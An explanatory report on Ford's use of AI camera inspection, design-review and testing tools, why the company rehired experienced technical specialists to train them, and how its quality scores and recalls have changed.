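Before a camera can check for this, engineers photograph the connection repeatedly and label each picture good or bad. A training program then adjusts a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Ford (2026) reported that at its plant in Hangzhou, China, 15 to 30 sample images and 3.5 hours of training were enough for a new model. Such small sets usually work only because engineers start with a network that has already been trained on a large collection of other pictures to distinguish shapes and textures.

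Engineers load the finished model onto the phone. On the line, the check then runs roughly as follows, by WardsAuto's account:

1. The workstation identifies the vehicle and its specification, because the correct part can differ from one version to the next. The Lincoln Nautilus, for example, has more than 300 combinations.
2. The phone photographs the connector as the vehicle passes. In a cramped spot, a worker can take the picture by hand.
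3. The model returns a pass or a fail. Models of this kind normally calculate a score first, say from 0 for surely good to 1 for surely faulty, and fail any part that scores above a threshold chosen by the engineers.
4. After a fail, the system alerts the operator and logs the problem in Ford's quality records.
5. The operator pushes the connector home, and a process coach at the station closes the entry and releases the vehicle. The plant can also stop the line.

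The main benefit is catching the fault early. Jason Barger, who manages Ford's vision systems, said that if a loose connector got to the end of the line, Ford might need several hours of heavy repair to reach it and make a "one second fix".

AiTriz uses a stream of video frames instead of a single photograph. If a worker's arm briefly blocks the view, the connector may still be visible in the next frame.

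Using phones instead of conventional industrial cameras also cut the cost of a station in Hangzhou from 150,000 yuan to about 30,000, and the setup time from four months to two weeks. Ford could therefore afford to check connections that would not have justified an industrial camera.

### How many cameras Ford has

Published figures for the size of the system differ, mainly because they come from different dates and cover different regions. Bend Bulletin's *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (2024) gives the earliest detailed count. CBT News, an outlet for car dealers, gives the figure of 900 cameras in its report on the hiring of the specialists.

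| Date | Source | Plants | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Bend Bulletin | about 20 worldwide | more than 300 MAIVS stations |
| 2025 | MENA TECH | not given | more than 700 MAIVS stations |
| Second half of 2025 | WardsAuto | 27 worldwide | not given |
| June 2026 | WardsAuto | 17 in North America | more than 1,000 workstations |
| June 2026 | CBT News | not given | 900 AI-assisted cameras |
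| June 2026 | Rogelberg | 33 worldwide | more than 1,000 cameras |

The 17 North American sites are presumably part of the 33 worldwide. The 900 figure may be an older count still circulating in June 2026, or may leave out some cameras. Either way, the number of stations roughly tripled in under two years, while Ford was also adding technical specialists.

### What the cameras have caught

Ford told WardsAuto that by June 2026 MAIVS had carried out 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 quality issues that a human worker might have missed. That is one flag for every 375 inspections.

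The total is hard to reconcile with an earlier Bend Bulletin report of more than 60 million inspections in 2023 alone. At that rate, Ford would have passed 150 million during 2025 even without the hundreds of stations it added. The newer total may cover only North America or a shorter period.

It is also unclear what Ford counts as a flag. If the 400,000 flags include every alarm, false alarms affected at most 0.27% of inspections, which would be a low rate. If they include only the faults that workers confirmed, the number of false alarms could be much higher. Under either reading, the figure doesn't show how many faults the cameras missed. To measure that, Ford would need to recheck parts that had passed or count the faults that turned up later.

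The rate was far lower in Hangzhou, where MAIVS had inspected 840,000 components and intercepted nearly 100 potential defects, or about one in 8,400. The plant may make fewer mistakes, or the cameras may be checking easier jobs.

Ford also reported 99.9% accuracy for its Chinese models, which sounds better than it is. If those 100 defects were the only ones among the 840,000 components, a system that passed every part would be right more than 99.98% of the time. A 99.9% accurate system would make about 840 errors on the same parts, more than eight times the 100 defects caught. Ford may have measured accuracy on a test set with a much higher share of faulty parts, but it did not describe the test.

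The best evidence that MAIVS works comes from the Van Dyke plant in Michigan, which makes transmissions and electric motors. Some oil pumps for hybrid vehicles were going into transmissions with a defect in a round rubber seal called a squish tube. Bend Bulletin gives the number of rejected pumps:

| Period | Rejected pumps |
|---|---|
| 2023, monthly average | 35 |
| June 2023, the worst month | 63 |
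| December 2023 | 26 |
| January 2024, when Ford installed MAIVS | 17 |
| February 2024 | 13 |
| March 2024 and through the summer | 0 |

These rejections are for faults found after the pump left its station, so they measure what earlier checks missed. Rejections were already below average in December, before the cameras arrived, and Ford may have made other changes at the same time. But a fall to zero that lasts for months is unlikely to be chance. The result covers only one part at one plant, and Ford presumably chose a success to show reporters.

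### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Faults are rare on a modern assembly line, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Ford.

Suppose cameras check 1,000,000 connections, of which 1 in 1,000 is faulty. The system catches 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It therefore catches 950 faulty connections, misses 50, and flags 9,990 good ones. Operators receive 10,940 alarms, of which only about 9% are real.

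Engineers can change this balance by moving the threshold, the score at which a part fails. Lowering it catches more faults but also flags more good parts, and raising it has the opposite effect. The table adds a lenient and a strict setting to the example, again with invented rates.

| Setting | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, flags 0.1% of good parts) | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
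| Middle (95%, 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Strict (99%, 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to check an alarm, and a missed connector takes three hours to repair at the end of the line. Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one adds about 25 hours of checking and saves 450 hours of repair. Moving from middle to strict adds 111 hours of checking and saves only 120 hours of repair, so the plant barely gains. The strict setting would be much worse if each alarm also stopped the line, but it might still be the right choice if a missed fault could cause a crash.

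This arithmetic assumes that operators check every alarm with equal care. At the strict setting, 49 out of 50 alarms are false, and operators who get used to that may start clearing alarms without looking. Some of the faults the camera caught would then go through.

Older inspection equipment also raised false alarms. IBM's *AI visual insights drive manufacturing efficiency gains* notes that systems based on fixed rules often flag good parts, which people must then reinspect. IBM sells the AI alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison. A trained model can learn to tolerate harmless variation, such as a shadow on a connector, but it still needs a threshold for flagging a part.

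### How human inspectors compare

Human inspectors make many errors too. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See (2015) tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the acceptable ones. The inspectors were trained and doing their usual kind of work, though small flaws in precision parts are harder to judge than whether a hose is attached.

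Faults are harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. This tendency would favour a camera on an assembly line, where a fault may turn up once in several hundred or several thousand parts, because a model gives the same photograph the same score at the end of a shift as at the start.

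Research shows that how well machine inspection works depends heavily on the task. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck, Scheler and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder set of test images because the leading methods had nearly solved the older sets, with scores less than one percentage point apart. The new set has more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects and very small defects. On a scale where 100% means marking the exact defective area and no sound areas, the best methods of the time averaged below 60%.

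Methods have probably improved since then, and the score doesn't measure the share of faults caught. The test was also harder than most of Ford's checks, because the models trained only on pictures of good products and had to find anything that looked abnormal. A MAIVS model only checks one known connector from a fixed position, and engineers have given it examples of the fault.

A model trained to tell seated connectors from unseated ones may miss unfamiliar faults, such as a cracked housing on a fully seated connector, because none of its bad examples had a crack. Training a model only on good parts and having it flag anything unusual can help, but it may then also flag harmless changes, such as a supplier's new shade of plastic.

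Other faults do not show in a photograph. During the 2023 Super Duty launch, workers drove 28,000 of the first trucks along a 25-mile route to find squeaks, rattles and infotainment glitches, according to Creative Collaboration's *Ford’s Kentucky Truck Plant road-tests a new strategy for quality* (2023).

In Ford's case, the systems' most important gap is that they miss design errors. Engineers label a picture "good" when the part matches the design, so more cameras, better training or a different threshold would not fix this.

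### AI that works from design requirements

To catch such an error, a person or software must examine the design itself. Charles Poon was referring to AI that does this when he said on the press call that Ford had expected good results from giving AI its design requirements. Ford has not publicly described the tool or tools he meant, so the following explains how such software works in general.

A vehicle has many thousands of written requirements, some of which a computer can easily check. If a wire must stay at least 30 millimetres from the exhaust, software can measure the distance in the digital model of the car and report any place where it is smaller. Other requirements have to be interpreted by an engineer. A language model can help by finding the ones that apply to a new part or by comparing them with a test report. A more advanced tool can propose a shape for the part that satisfies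 the requirements the tool has been given.

All of these tools check a design against a list, so they depend on the list being complete. If the 30-millimetre rule dates from an engine that ran cooler, the software will still pass a new design that keeps the wire 32 millimetres away, because the design meets the requirement. An engineer who remembers melted wires on an earlier truck might ask for 50.

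An operator on the line can look at a connector and know within seconds whether the camera was right. When a design tool wrongly passes a design, the problem may not appear until customers have driven the vehicle for several years, and by then Ford may have used the same requirement on other models. This makes it easier for a company to place too much trust in a design tool than in a camera.

Ford also uses AI to analyse physical tests. In *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026), an interview with a Ford communications manager, Poon said that engine and transmission tests produce hundreds of complicated traces a day, which are curves recording how the hardware behaved. He said people find it hard to spot the one that differs slightly. Ford's tool learns what a normal trace looks like and flags departures from it, so engineers can correct the manufacturing process.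 Poon was enthusiastic about the tool in the interview, which appeared in August 2026, two months after his admission about AI. But the tool, like a camera check, compares one unit with others of the same design. If all the engines share a weakness, the tool treats it as normal.

### Automated software tests

Ford's third group of tools tests the software that runs in its vehicles. A test program puts the software into a certain state, sends it a series of inputs and compares its response with the expected one. Most of these tests don't require a physical car, so a company can run them in large numbers.

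It needs large numbers because ordinary actions can happen in so many ways. ArcaMax reported Kumar Galhotra's example of a driver who opens the door, sits down, starts the vehicle and fastens the seat belt. One driver might get in 100 milliseconds after opening the door, while another takes far longer. Those four actions can occur in 24 orders. If each can also be fast, medium or slow, there are 81 combinations of speed for each order, or 1,944 cases in all. Some are physically unlikely, but the total also leaves out a weak battery, a connected phone and any other conditions that might exist in the car.

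Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026) reported that Ford uses more than 100,000 AI-powered tests to look for edge cases, which are rare combinations of conditions that a programmer may not have planned for. Ford's release refers to "hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios" and does not mention AI in describing them. The numbers may differ because one test can cover several scenarios. The AI's role is less clear. It could invent unusual scenarios or sort the failures, while ordinary software runs the tests.

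The tests are most useful after a late change, because fixing one function can break another and engineers cannot repeat months of manual testing each time. Poon said that because the tests were so automated, Ford could "rapidly run back through the entire validation process" before the software reached a customer. Ford has also set up a 40-person software quality team.

Automated tests have the same weakness as the design tools, because someone must first decide what the software should do. If the specification allows three seconds for the rearview image to appear, but the legal limit is two, a test written from the specification will pass software that breaks the law.

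### Which of the tools fell short

Ford has not named the tool that disappointed it. It also has not published how often the tool missed faults or raised false alarms, or how AI compared with the people it supposedly replaced. Readers can only infer which tool fell short, and how, from the executives' wording and what Ford did afterwards.

Poon seems to have meant the design tools. He mentioned design requirements and described having experienced engineers train the tools as the remedy. The specialists' main job, reviewing designs before production, also fits this reading. If the problem had been cameras missing loose connectors, Ford would more likely have bought better cameras or added inspectors than recruited experts in engine or brake design.

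Reporters quoted Poon differently. In the Bloomberg text that TTNews reprinted, he spoke of "ingesting the design requirements that we had", whereas Carscoops has "adjusting". If he said "adjusting", then Ford changed its requirements, and the sentence does not show that it fed them to an AI. "Ingesting" is more likely, because engineers commonly use the word for loading data into software and it fits his complaint on the same call about the information used for training.

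The case against the vision systems comes mostly from the coverage. CBT News mentioned the 900 cameras after Galhotra's remark about automated quality systems, and wrote that the cameras "could not replace the trained eye of an experienced technician". The OECD monitor notes in its entry that Business Insider's article of 25 June mentioned AiTriz and MAIVS. The monitor also referred to the "malfunction or misapplication" of AI in production, which are different faults, when explaining why it counted a report by Inc. as an AI incident. None of this is a statement by Ford that the cameras had failed.

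Ford's spending suggests that it was satisfied with its inspection cameras. It installed 40 new inspection systems in Michigan in the first part of 2026, and Motor1 reported after the press call that Ford would still invest heavily in AI quality checks. In August, IBM (2026) announced work on an AI visual inspection platform with Changan Ford, Ford's joint venture in China. This is evidence that Ford had confidence in the cameras, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because a company can expand a faulty system, especially a cheap one. Barger told the industry audience that "defects could escape from the point of fit", the station where a worker installs the part. Still, it would be odd for Ford to triple the number of stations if these were the tools it regretted relying on.

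The 100,000 software tests are unlikely to be what fell short, because The Next Web's article lists them among the things Ford added to solve its problems. The testing they replaced may well have fallen short. Poon said Ford used to find software bugs late in development because it was not making full use of rapid changes to the code. He was criticising how Ford organised the work and did not blame AI.

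Galhotra's broader phrase could include equipment that doesn't use AI. The monitoring system in Kentucky that detected a defective sensor in a truck's reclining seat in 2023, after which the line stopped, may be one example. Ford could have relied too heavily on such checks without any AI being at fault.

The claim that AI failed at the specialists' work is therefore partly right. Ford expected AI to produce good designs from written requirements, and according to Poon, it did not. That task overlaps with the specialists' work, but Ford has not said that it ever gave their whole job to software or that people had stopped reviewing designs. The cameras were used for plant inspectors' work, and they seem to have worked well at Van Dyke.

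## What experienced engineers add, and how they train the AI tools

Charles Poon's remark that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it" condenses an argument about why Ford's design tools disappointed. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Written design requirements record only part of what prevents a car from failing.
2. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which is what an experienced person can do or notice but has not written down.
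3. An AI tool built from the requirements alone lacks that knowledge.
4. The engineers who had it were leaving Ford before the tools could benefit from it.

The first step is hardly controversial, since engineers often write a requirement only after something has gone wrong. The last step is Poon's own account, as Moore relayed it. The steps in between are easier to dispute, because experts might be able to write down far more than they have, and a model might learn what it needs from other data.

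### Whether experts can put their knowledge into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say which features they went by. Cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they start to fall, but few could state that rule.

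Polanyi was interested in knowledge that is hard to put into words, but companies also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. An editor's note in The Autopian says this happened at Chrysler, where the company had recorded too few best practices and many veterans took theirs with them when they left. Chrysler also encouraged staff to change departments every two years, so few became experts in one subject. If asked in time, the right engineer can write down the safe distance between a wire and a hot exhaust pipe in one line, but it is much harder to record how an engineer can tell from a drawing that a bracket will crack.

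Research on experts suggests that written instructions leave out a lot. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The length of one electrical lead mattered, for example, and some builders had copied a short lead from a working model without knowing it was important.

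Structured questioning can recover some of what experts leave out when they teach. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (Sullivan, Yates, Inaba and colleagues, 2014) compared three surgeons' filmed lessons on an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck with a full list of steps that other surgeons helped draw up. On average, the teachers left out 73% of the decisions a surgeon has to make. In later interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questioning. Three surgeons are a small sample, and an operation differs from a design review, but the result suggests that Ford could have recorded a good part of what its veterans knew by interviewing them before they left, and probably more than by asking them to write a manual.

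Experts can still teach a model things they cannot put into words. Software now recognises faces, Polanyi's own example, because engineers trained it on labelled photographs, without anyone writing down what makes a face recognisable. Similarly, an engineer could mark several hundred old bracket designs as sound or doubtful without explaining each judgement. But the marking requires someone with good judgement, so the argument still partly holds. Ford's tools needed the veterans, or very good records of how earlier designs had turned out, even if the veterans did not have to write down everything they knew.

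### What data can reveal that experts miss

The main objection to Poon's argument is based on such records. A carmaker has millions of warranty claims, along with readings from test benches and cars on the road. A model might find patterns in this data that no engineer has noticed, in which case the missing veterans would matter less.

In the August 2026 interview with Ghacham, Poon said Ford's tool for analysing engine and transmission tests compares each result with "thousands or hundreds of thousands of other cases", which goes "beyond the normal human expert capability". He said finding anomalies this way could prevent failures as much as ten years later. Ford's engine plants use AI in a similar way. According to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*, the software can flag an engine as unusual even when every component is within its specified limits. Such a tool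 can therefore find faults that the written requirements would allow.

Poon's remarks in August are compatible with those in June, because the tool can only compare hardware that Ford has already built, and a new design has no such history. If Ford chooses a seal two years before production begins, and the seal typically fails in its fifth year, Ford won't have good evidence of the problem until seven years after the decision. An engineer who saw a similar seal fail on an older truck could object when Ford was choosing the new one. A model could also object if it had records of the older truck and could tell that the two seals were alike in the ways relevant to the failure.

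Warranty data also need human interpretation. A customer who reports a "clunk when turning" may have a worn joint, a loose engine mount or an unsecured jack in the boot. Ford advertised for a *CTT Technical Analyst* to sort claims with AI tools and send them to the right engineering team. The analyst also reviews wrongly sorted claims to improve the AI models. Ford asked for only two years' experience, which suggests it does not need veterans for all of this correction.

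The objection therefore works well for manufacturing faults, where there are many similar units to compare, but less well for new designs, which Poon's admission was about.

### What the specialists do

A Ford job advertisement gives the most detailed account of a technical specialist's duties. Ford wanted an expert on the electronic modules that control "enclosures", such as door locks, tailgates and the front boot of an electric car. Applicants needed an engineering degree and at least ten years of direct experience with automotive electronics. The advertisement does not show whether the person hired is among the 350, but the title is the same and the duties match what executives described.

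The specialist maintains Ford's requirements for these modules and leads technical reviews with the suppliers that make them. When a module fails, the specialist documents how it failed and uses that to improve the requirements. The specialist also checks suppliers' test data, visits plants, and signs off the enclosure systems at set stages of a vehicle's development, so the job appears to include some authority to delay a design that isn't ready.

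Executives put more emphasis on the mandatory weekly design reviews. In a peer review, engineers who did not create a design examine it for ways it could fail. Mulach's *AI fumbles led Ford to re-hire senior engineers* quotes Poon as saying that experienced engineers had practice in finding problems "before they creep into the system". A weekly schedule helps because changes get more expensive as a design advances. Moving a hole on a drawing takes minutes, but moving it after a supplier has built the tooling can take months. Ford has not published how many designs the reviews cover or how many faults they have found.

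Carscoops also reported daily problem-solving meetings, which it listed separately from the specialists' work. Meetings this frequent are presumably for problems that have already appeared in testing or production, while the weekly reviews are for finding problems before that point.

The third duty is teaching. Ford's advertisement asked for someone to run training and seminars and mentor Ford's design engineers and the staff who support its suppliers. In its statement to Rogelberg, the company also mentioned "teaching the next generation to prevent problems before they ever start". The example of Collins's laser builders suggests why Ford might want specialists to work next to younger engineers instead of just writing guides for them. A junior engineer who sits through fifty reviews can pick up habits the specialist would never have thought to mention.

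Much of the specialists' experience still ends up in documents. Ford advertised for a quality engineer in engine development who would work with technical specialists to keep failure analyses, test methods and design rules up to date. Any AI tool that uses those documents would benefit, even if no specialist worked on the tool itself.

### The Explorer tailgate

Public accounts of the hiring give only one named example of a fault that a specialist caught. Carscoops, citing *Automotive News*, reports that Ford was preparing to launch a new option on the Explorer SUV. During early testing, technical specialist Samuel Matt and Matt's team discovered that part of the manual tailgate closure was not working. They found the problem before the launch, so no customer received a vehicle with it. Carscoops called it a major problem and one of many such cases.

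The account does not explain which part failed, why, or how Ford fixed it. It also does not mention an AI tool approving the design. The case shows the kind of work Ford wants from its specialists, but it is weak evidence that only a veteran could have done it, because many competent testers would notice a tailgate that doesn't close properly. It would be stronger evidence if Matt had predicted the failure from a drawing, or had known from an earlier vehicle which test would expose it.

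A year earlier, Jim Farley had used a different tailgate to argue that robots still lacked some human skills. According to Fortune (2025), he described a worker at a German plant who used a contraption made from a bicycle tyre, a wheel and a wooden slat to close a truck tailgate that had got stuck on the line. The repair was clever but left the cause of the jam in place for the next truck, and the specialists' job is to remove such causes.

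### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers commonly look for causes of failure in advance with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a structured review that lists how a part could fail, how badly, how often, and how likely they are to catch the fault. The review can cover faults in the design (design FMEA) or mistakes in making the part (process FMEA). Ford also uses the method beyond its cars, making both types central to an engineering job at Ford Energy, its energy-storage business.

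In the traditional version, a team gives each possible failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity measures the harm, and occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen. A high detection rating means that the planned checks would probably miss the fault. The team multiplies the three ratings and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

This hypothetical example does not come from Ford. Suppose a brake hose could rub against a bracket until it leaks. The team rates severity at 9, because the driver could lose braking power, and occurrence at 3, because the hose touches the bracket only when the wheels are fully turned and the suspension is compressed. The planned test never combines those two conditions, so the team rates detection at 7. The product is 9 × 3 × 7 = 189.

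An experienced engineer suggests a test that does combine them. The detection rating falls to 2 and the product to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. The hose is no safer yet, but Ford would now probably discover the rubbing in time to move the bracket.

One known flaw in multiplying the ratings is that very different risks can have the same product. A piece of trim that often rattles might have a severity of 3, an occurrence of 9 and a detection of 7, which also makes 189. In 2019 the main American and German industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group and the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product with a rating called Action Priority. Teams find the priority, which is high, medium or low, in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either improve the design or its checks, or record why the existing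 ones are good enough.

| Illustrative case | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hose, original test | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | High |
| Brake hose, better test | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 | Low |
| Brake hose, clip keeps it off the bracket | 9 | 1 | 7 | 63 | Low |
| Rattling trim | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 | Medium |

The product also gives an odd result in the third row. A clip that almost eliminates the rubbing scores slightly worse than a test that only reveals it, although most engineers would prefer the clip. Action Priority rates both as low.

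Neither method can score a failure that nobody has listed. If no one on the team thinks of turning the wheels with the suspension compressed, the brake hose failure is never listed. Experience probably matters most here, because an engineer who has seen a hose wear through will list it from memory.

Ford uses AI here too. Its job advertisement for a *Forward Model Quality Infotainment Engineer* listed "AI-assisted DFMEA review tools" among the software that applicants should know or be willing to learn (DFMEA is short for design FMEA). Ford did not explain how the tools work. Such software could compare a new analysis with older ones and point out failures that the team had left out, as long as someone had recorded them before. This is the clearest public sign that Ford uses AI in design reviews, though Poon may have had other tools in mind.

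### Longer tests and daily teardowns

Ford has also changed how it tests its hardware. Carscoops reported that Ford now tests vehicles to the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles. Poon was more cautious, telling Ghacham that this is a target Ford hopes nearly all its major engines and transmissions will "eventually" meet. The previous target was 10 years or 150,000 miles. Ford also uses data from customers' vehicles to make its tests reflect unusual habits, such as leaving the engine idling for long periods.

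Driving 225,000 miles at 60 miles an hour would take more than five months without stopping. Engineers save time by making the test harsher than normal driving. The life of a ball bearing, for example, falls roughly with the cube of the load, so doubling the load does the same damage in an eighth of the time, or about 20 days. Ford runs its engines through extreme heat, constant stopping and starting, and long periods at full throttle. Afterwards, it takes them apart and analyses the oil for traces of metal, which can show that a bearing or gear is wearing too fast even though the engine still runs perfectly.

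Harsh conditions don't speed up every kind of damage equally. A test that wears out a bearing in 20 days may barely affect a rubber seal that would have hardened over ten winters. Engineers have to decide which conditions to exaggerate, and having seen how old engines fail helps them choose.

Ford uses the longer tests to check the design and daily teardowns mainly to check production. Before 2025, its engine plants took an engine apart about once every three months, or when something looked suspicious, according to Automotive Addicts. They now do it every day, a practice Ford copied from its plant in Valencia, Spain. Neil Wilson, manager of the Essex Engine Plant in Ontario, said Ford uses AI to try to identify the engines most likely to have problems, the Miami Herald reported. Poon said that when a teardown reveals a fault, Ford holds the shipment until it has dealt with the problem.

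The choice of which engines to take apart makes a large difference, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that for ten days, one engine in 100 has a certain fault. A plant that takes apart one randomly chosen engine a day has about a 10% chance of finding the fault in that time. If the software can pick engines that are ten times as likely to be faulty, the chance rises to about 65%. Under the old schedule, the plant probably would not have opened any engines in those ten days.

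Guessing Headlights reported one success, in which a teardown revealed a badly fitted circlip, a small spring ring that stops the pin between a piston and its connecting rod from sliding out. Ford found it soon enough to limit the problem to a few hundred vehicles. This may be the fault described in a recall report filed with NHTSA, which covers 210 Explorers built between 17 and 26 February 2026 whose engines may lack a circlip. If so, the teardown probably took place at a plant other than Essex, which makes V8s, because those Explorers have 2.3-litre engines. Ford told dealers to repair any unsold vehicles before delivery. A fault can add to Ford's recall count even if Ford catches it within days.

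Another fault reached customers before Ford acted. During a routine production audit on 13 March 2026, technicians at the Cleveland Engine Plant found an engine with a dislodged roller finger follower (a small lever that helps open a valve), according to AutoGuide's *Ford Explorers, Rangers, and Broncos Recalled For Engine Failure* (2026). Within days, Ford traced a noisy engine in a customer's Ranger to the same problem. It eventually identified nine warranty claims and three other reports, then issued the recall.

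None of these accounts describes the technical specialists running the teardowns or designing the longer tests. Ford introduced these checks in the same years as it hired the specialists, as part of the same effort to find faults earlier, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### How an expert can improve an AI tool

Bloomberg's article, in SupplyChainBrain's version, described the specialists as having "reprogrammed" AI tools, whereas Poon spoke of training them. Reprogramming could mean adding a fixed rule, such as a larger minimum distance between a wire and the exhaust. Training usually means giving a model better examples. Ford has not published what its specialists did, but the general practice is well established. For a tool that looks for wiring at risk of heat damage, it might go like this:

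1. **Name the failure pattern.** The expert explains that insulation has melted on earlier trucks where a wire ran close to the exhaust and little air reached it. Without this, the team might collect data on distance alone and ignore airflow.
2. **Choose and label examples.** The expert goes through old designs and marks which were safe and which were not. The most useful examples are often the misleading ones, such as a wire that ran very close to the exhaust but stayed cool behind a heat shield.
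3. **Set the threshold.** As with the cameras, someone must choose the score that triggers an alarm. A missed design fault may cost a recall, so the expert would probably accept many false alarms.
4. **Add tests.** The team keeps some known failures out of the training data and checks whether the tool finds them. The expert can also invent difficult cases, such as an old wiring layout with a hotter engine.
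5. **Review the alerts.** Once engineers start using the tool, the expert checks its warnings and looks for faults it missed. The corrected cases become new examples, and the team trains the model again.

Ford has confirmed parts of this process, though often for work other than training AI.

| Step | What Ford has confirmed | What it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Name failure patterns | Specialists document failures and use them to improve requirements | That they do so for AI tools |
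| Choose and label examples | Experienced people had to train the tools | Which examples they used, or how they labelled them |
| Set thresholds | Nothing | This step is general practice |
| Add tests | Specialists help update test methods for hardware | That they test the AI tools |
| Review alerts | Analysts correct wrongly sorted warranty claims to improve AI models | That the 350 specialists do this |

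Moore wrote that the specialists improve the data used to train AI tools. The Next Web wrote that they were rebuilding the "data pipelines", the systems that collect and prepare such data. Both descriptions fit the second step, but neither is a direct quotation from Ford.

The process also depends on the experts being right. Two veterans may label the same design differently, and a model trained on their labels will reproduce any mistake they share. Experience can also mislead when the technology changes. An engineer who has spent thirty years on petrol engines has learned a lot about heat and vibration, but less about how a battery pack ages. Testing the tool against real failures, as in the fourth step, checks the experts as well as the model.

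### Whether the specialists are training their replacements

If specialists can pass their judgement to a tool, Ford may eventually need fewer of them. Rosenholtz inferred this in Motor1's report, which described the hiring as possibly "a temporary victory" for human workers and said that Ford had brought the specialists back "to train their own replacements". Ford had said that the specialists were helping to improve its AI, but not that their jobs would end when the AI was good enough.

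Ford describes AI and experienced engineers as working together. It told Motor1 that the specialists "work alongside newer team members" and teach the next generation, so the successors it mentions are younger engineers. Poon told Ghacham that Ford was using AI to "supercharge our engineers". But Ford did not promise in any of these statements to keep 350 specialists, and if AI helps each engineer review more designs, Ford could end up with better reviews or fewer engineers. Farley's prediction that AI would replace half of white-collar workers makes Motor1's suspicion understandable.

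How much the tools could take over from the specialists depends largely on how quickly the specialists' knowledge goes out of date. A well-trained tool could catch most failures for years with little help if they repeat old patterns, but if new engines, suppliers and batteries keep causing new kinds of failure, someone must keep identifying these and adding them to the training data. Ford's recalls suggest a mixture, with some faults recurring across many models and others limited to one part.

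Replacing the specialists with software could also make it harder to train new ones. Poon told *Automotive News* that the experts Ford needed "have the scars on their back", meaning they had learned from things going wrong. Younger engineers might get fewer chances to learn this way if software catches their mistakes first, unless someone makes them work out why the software flagged those mistakes.

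The specialists' expectations also matter, because Ford needs their cooperation to learn what they know. One reader with 26 years in a single industry commented under The Autopian's article that they had never written anything down because nobody had appreciated or paid for their expertise. An engineer who expects to lose their job to the tool has even less reason to be thorough. Ford has not said whether it rewards specialists for training its AI or gives them any assurance about their jobs.

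## Whether Ford's quality has improved

In a J.D. Power study, buyers of new Fords reported far fewer problems in 2026 than a year earlier. But Ford's three-year-old cars did worse than average in another J.D. Power study, and by November the company had recalled more vehicles than in all of 2025. These results mostly concern cars of different ages, so they can all be true.

### How the Initial Quality Study works

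For the 2026 study, J.D. Power surveyed 78,514 people who had bought or leased a 2026 model. After 90 days with the vehicle, they answered 227 questions about it. J.D. Power combined their answers with dealers' records of repair visits and sorted the problems into ten categories, such as seats, powertrain (the engine and transmission) and infotainment (the screen, audio and phone connections). Ford's score of 152 PP100 means about one and a half problems per vehicle.

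A "problem" can be a broken part or something the owner finds annoying. An awkward cupholder counts, as Cars.com's *These Car Brands Have the Best Initial Quality for 2025 Models* points out. Cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement in 2026, because carmakers made them easier to reach and able to hold more sizes of bottle. But a fuel injector that will crack in its fifth year does not affect the score.

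Unlike its brand scores, J.D. Power's awards for individual plants count only defects and malfunctions, not annoyances. The top award for the Americas in 2026 went to a Hyundai plant in Mexico. Ford's vehicles could still have few defects on average, but J.D. Power's release does not give brand scores for defects and malfunctions alone.

### Ford's gain of 41 points

The scores for 2025 come from Cars.com and those for 2026 from J.D. Power.

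| | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | 41 (21%) |
| Nissan | 169 | 156 | 13 (8%) |
| Porsche | 188 | 138 | 50 (27%) |
| All brands | 192 | 175 | 17 (9%) |
| Mass-market brands | 187 | 177 | 10 (5%) |
| Premium brands | 203 | 169 | 34 (17%) |

Ford improved by 24 points more than the industry. If it had only matched the industry's improvement, it would have scored 176. Premium brands account for much of that improvement, so Ford compares even better with mass-market brands, beating their average improvement by 31 points.

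Ford came third among all brands, behind Porsche and Genesis, which scored 151. In 2025 it was 14th overall and 10th among mass-market brands. Its lead over Nissan, the second-placed mass-market brand, is only four points and could be partly luck. If 5,000 owners of each brand had answered and problems occurred at random, chance alone would typically shift the gap by two or three points, but it could not plausibly produce a fall of 41 points.

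Ford's rank in 2023 is less clear. Its press release and Carscoops both put it 15th among mainstream brands, but the version on Ford's website gives 15th in the main text and 16th in the questions and answers at the end. Fifteenth is the better figure to use, though the difference hardly matters. Some accounts give 23rd, which is probably Ford's rank among all brands, including premium ones. If so, it does not conflict with the other two figures, and the comparable rank for 2026 is third overall, not first among mainstream brands.

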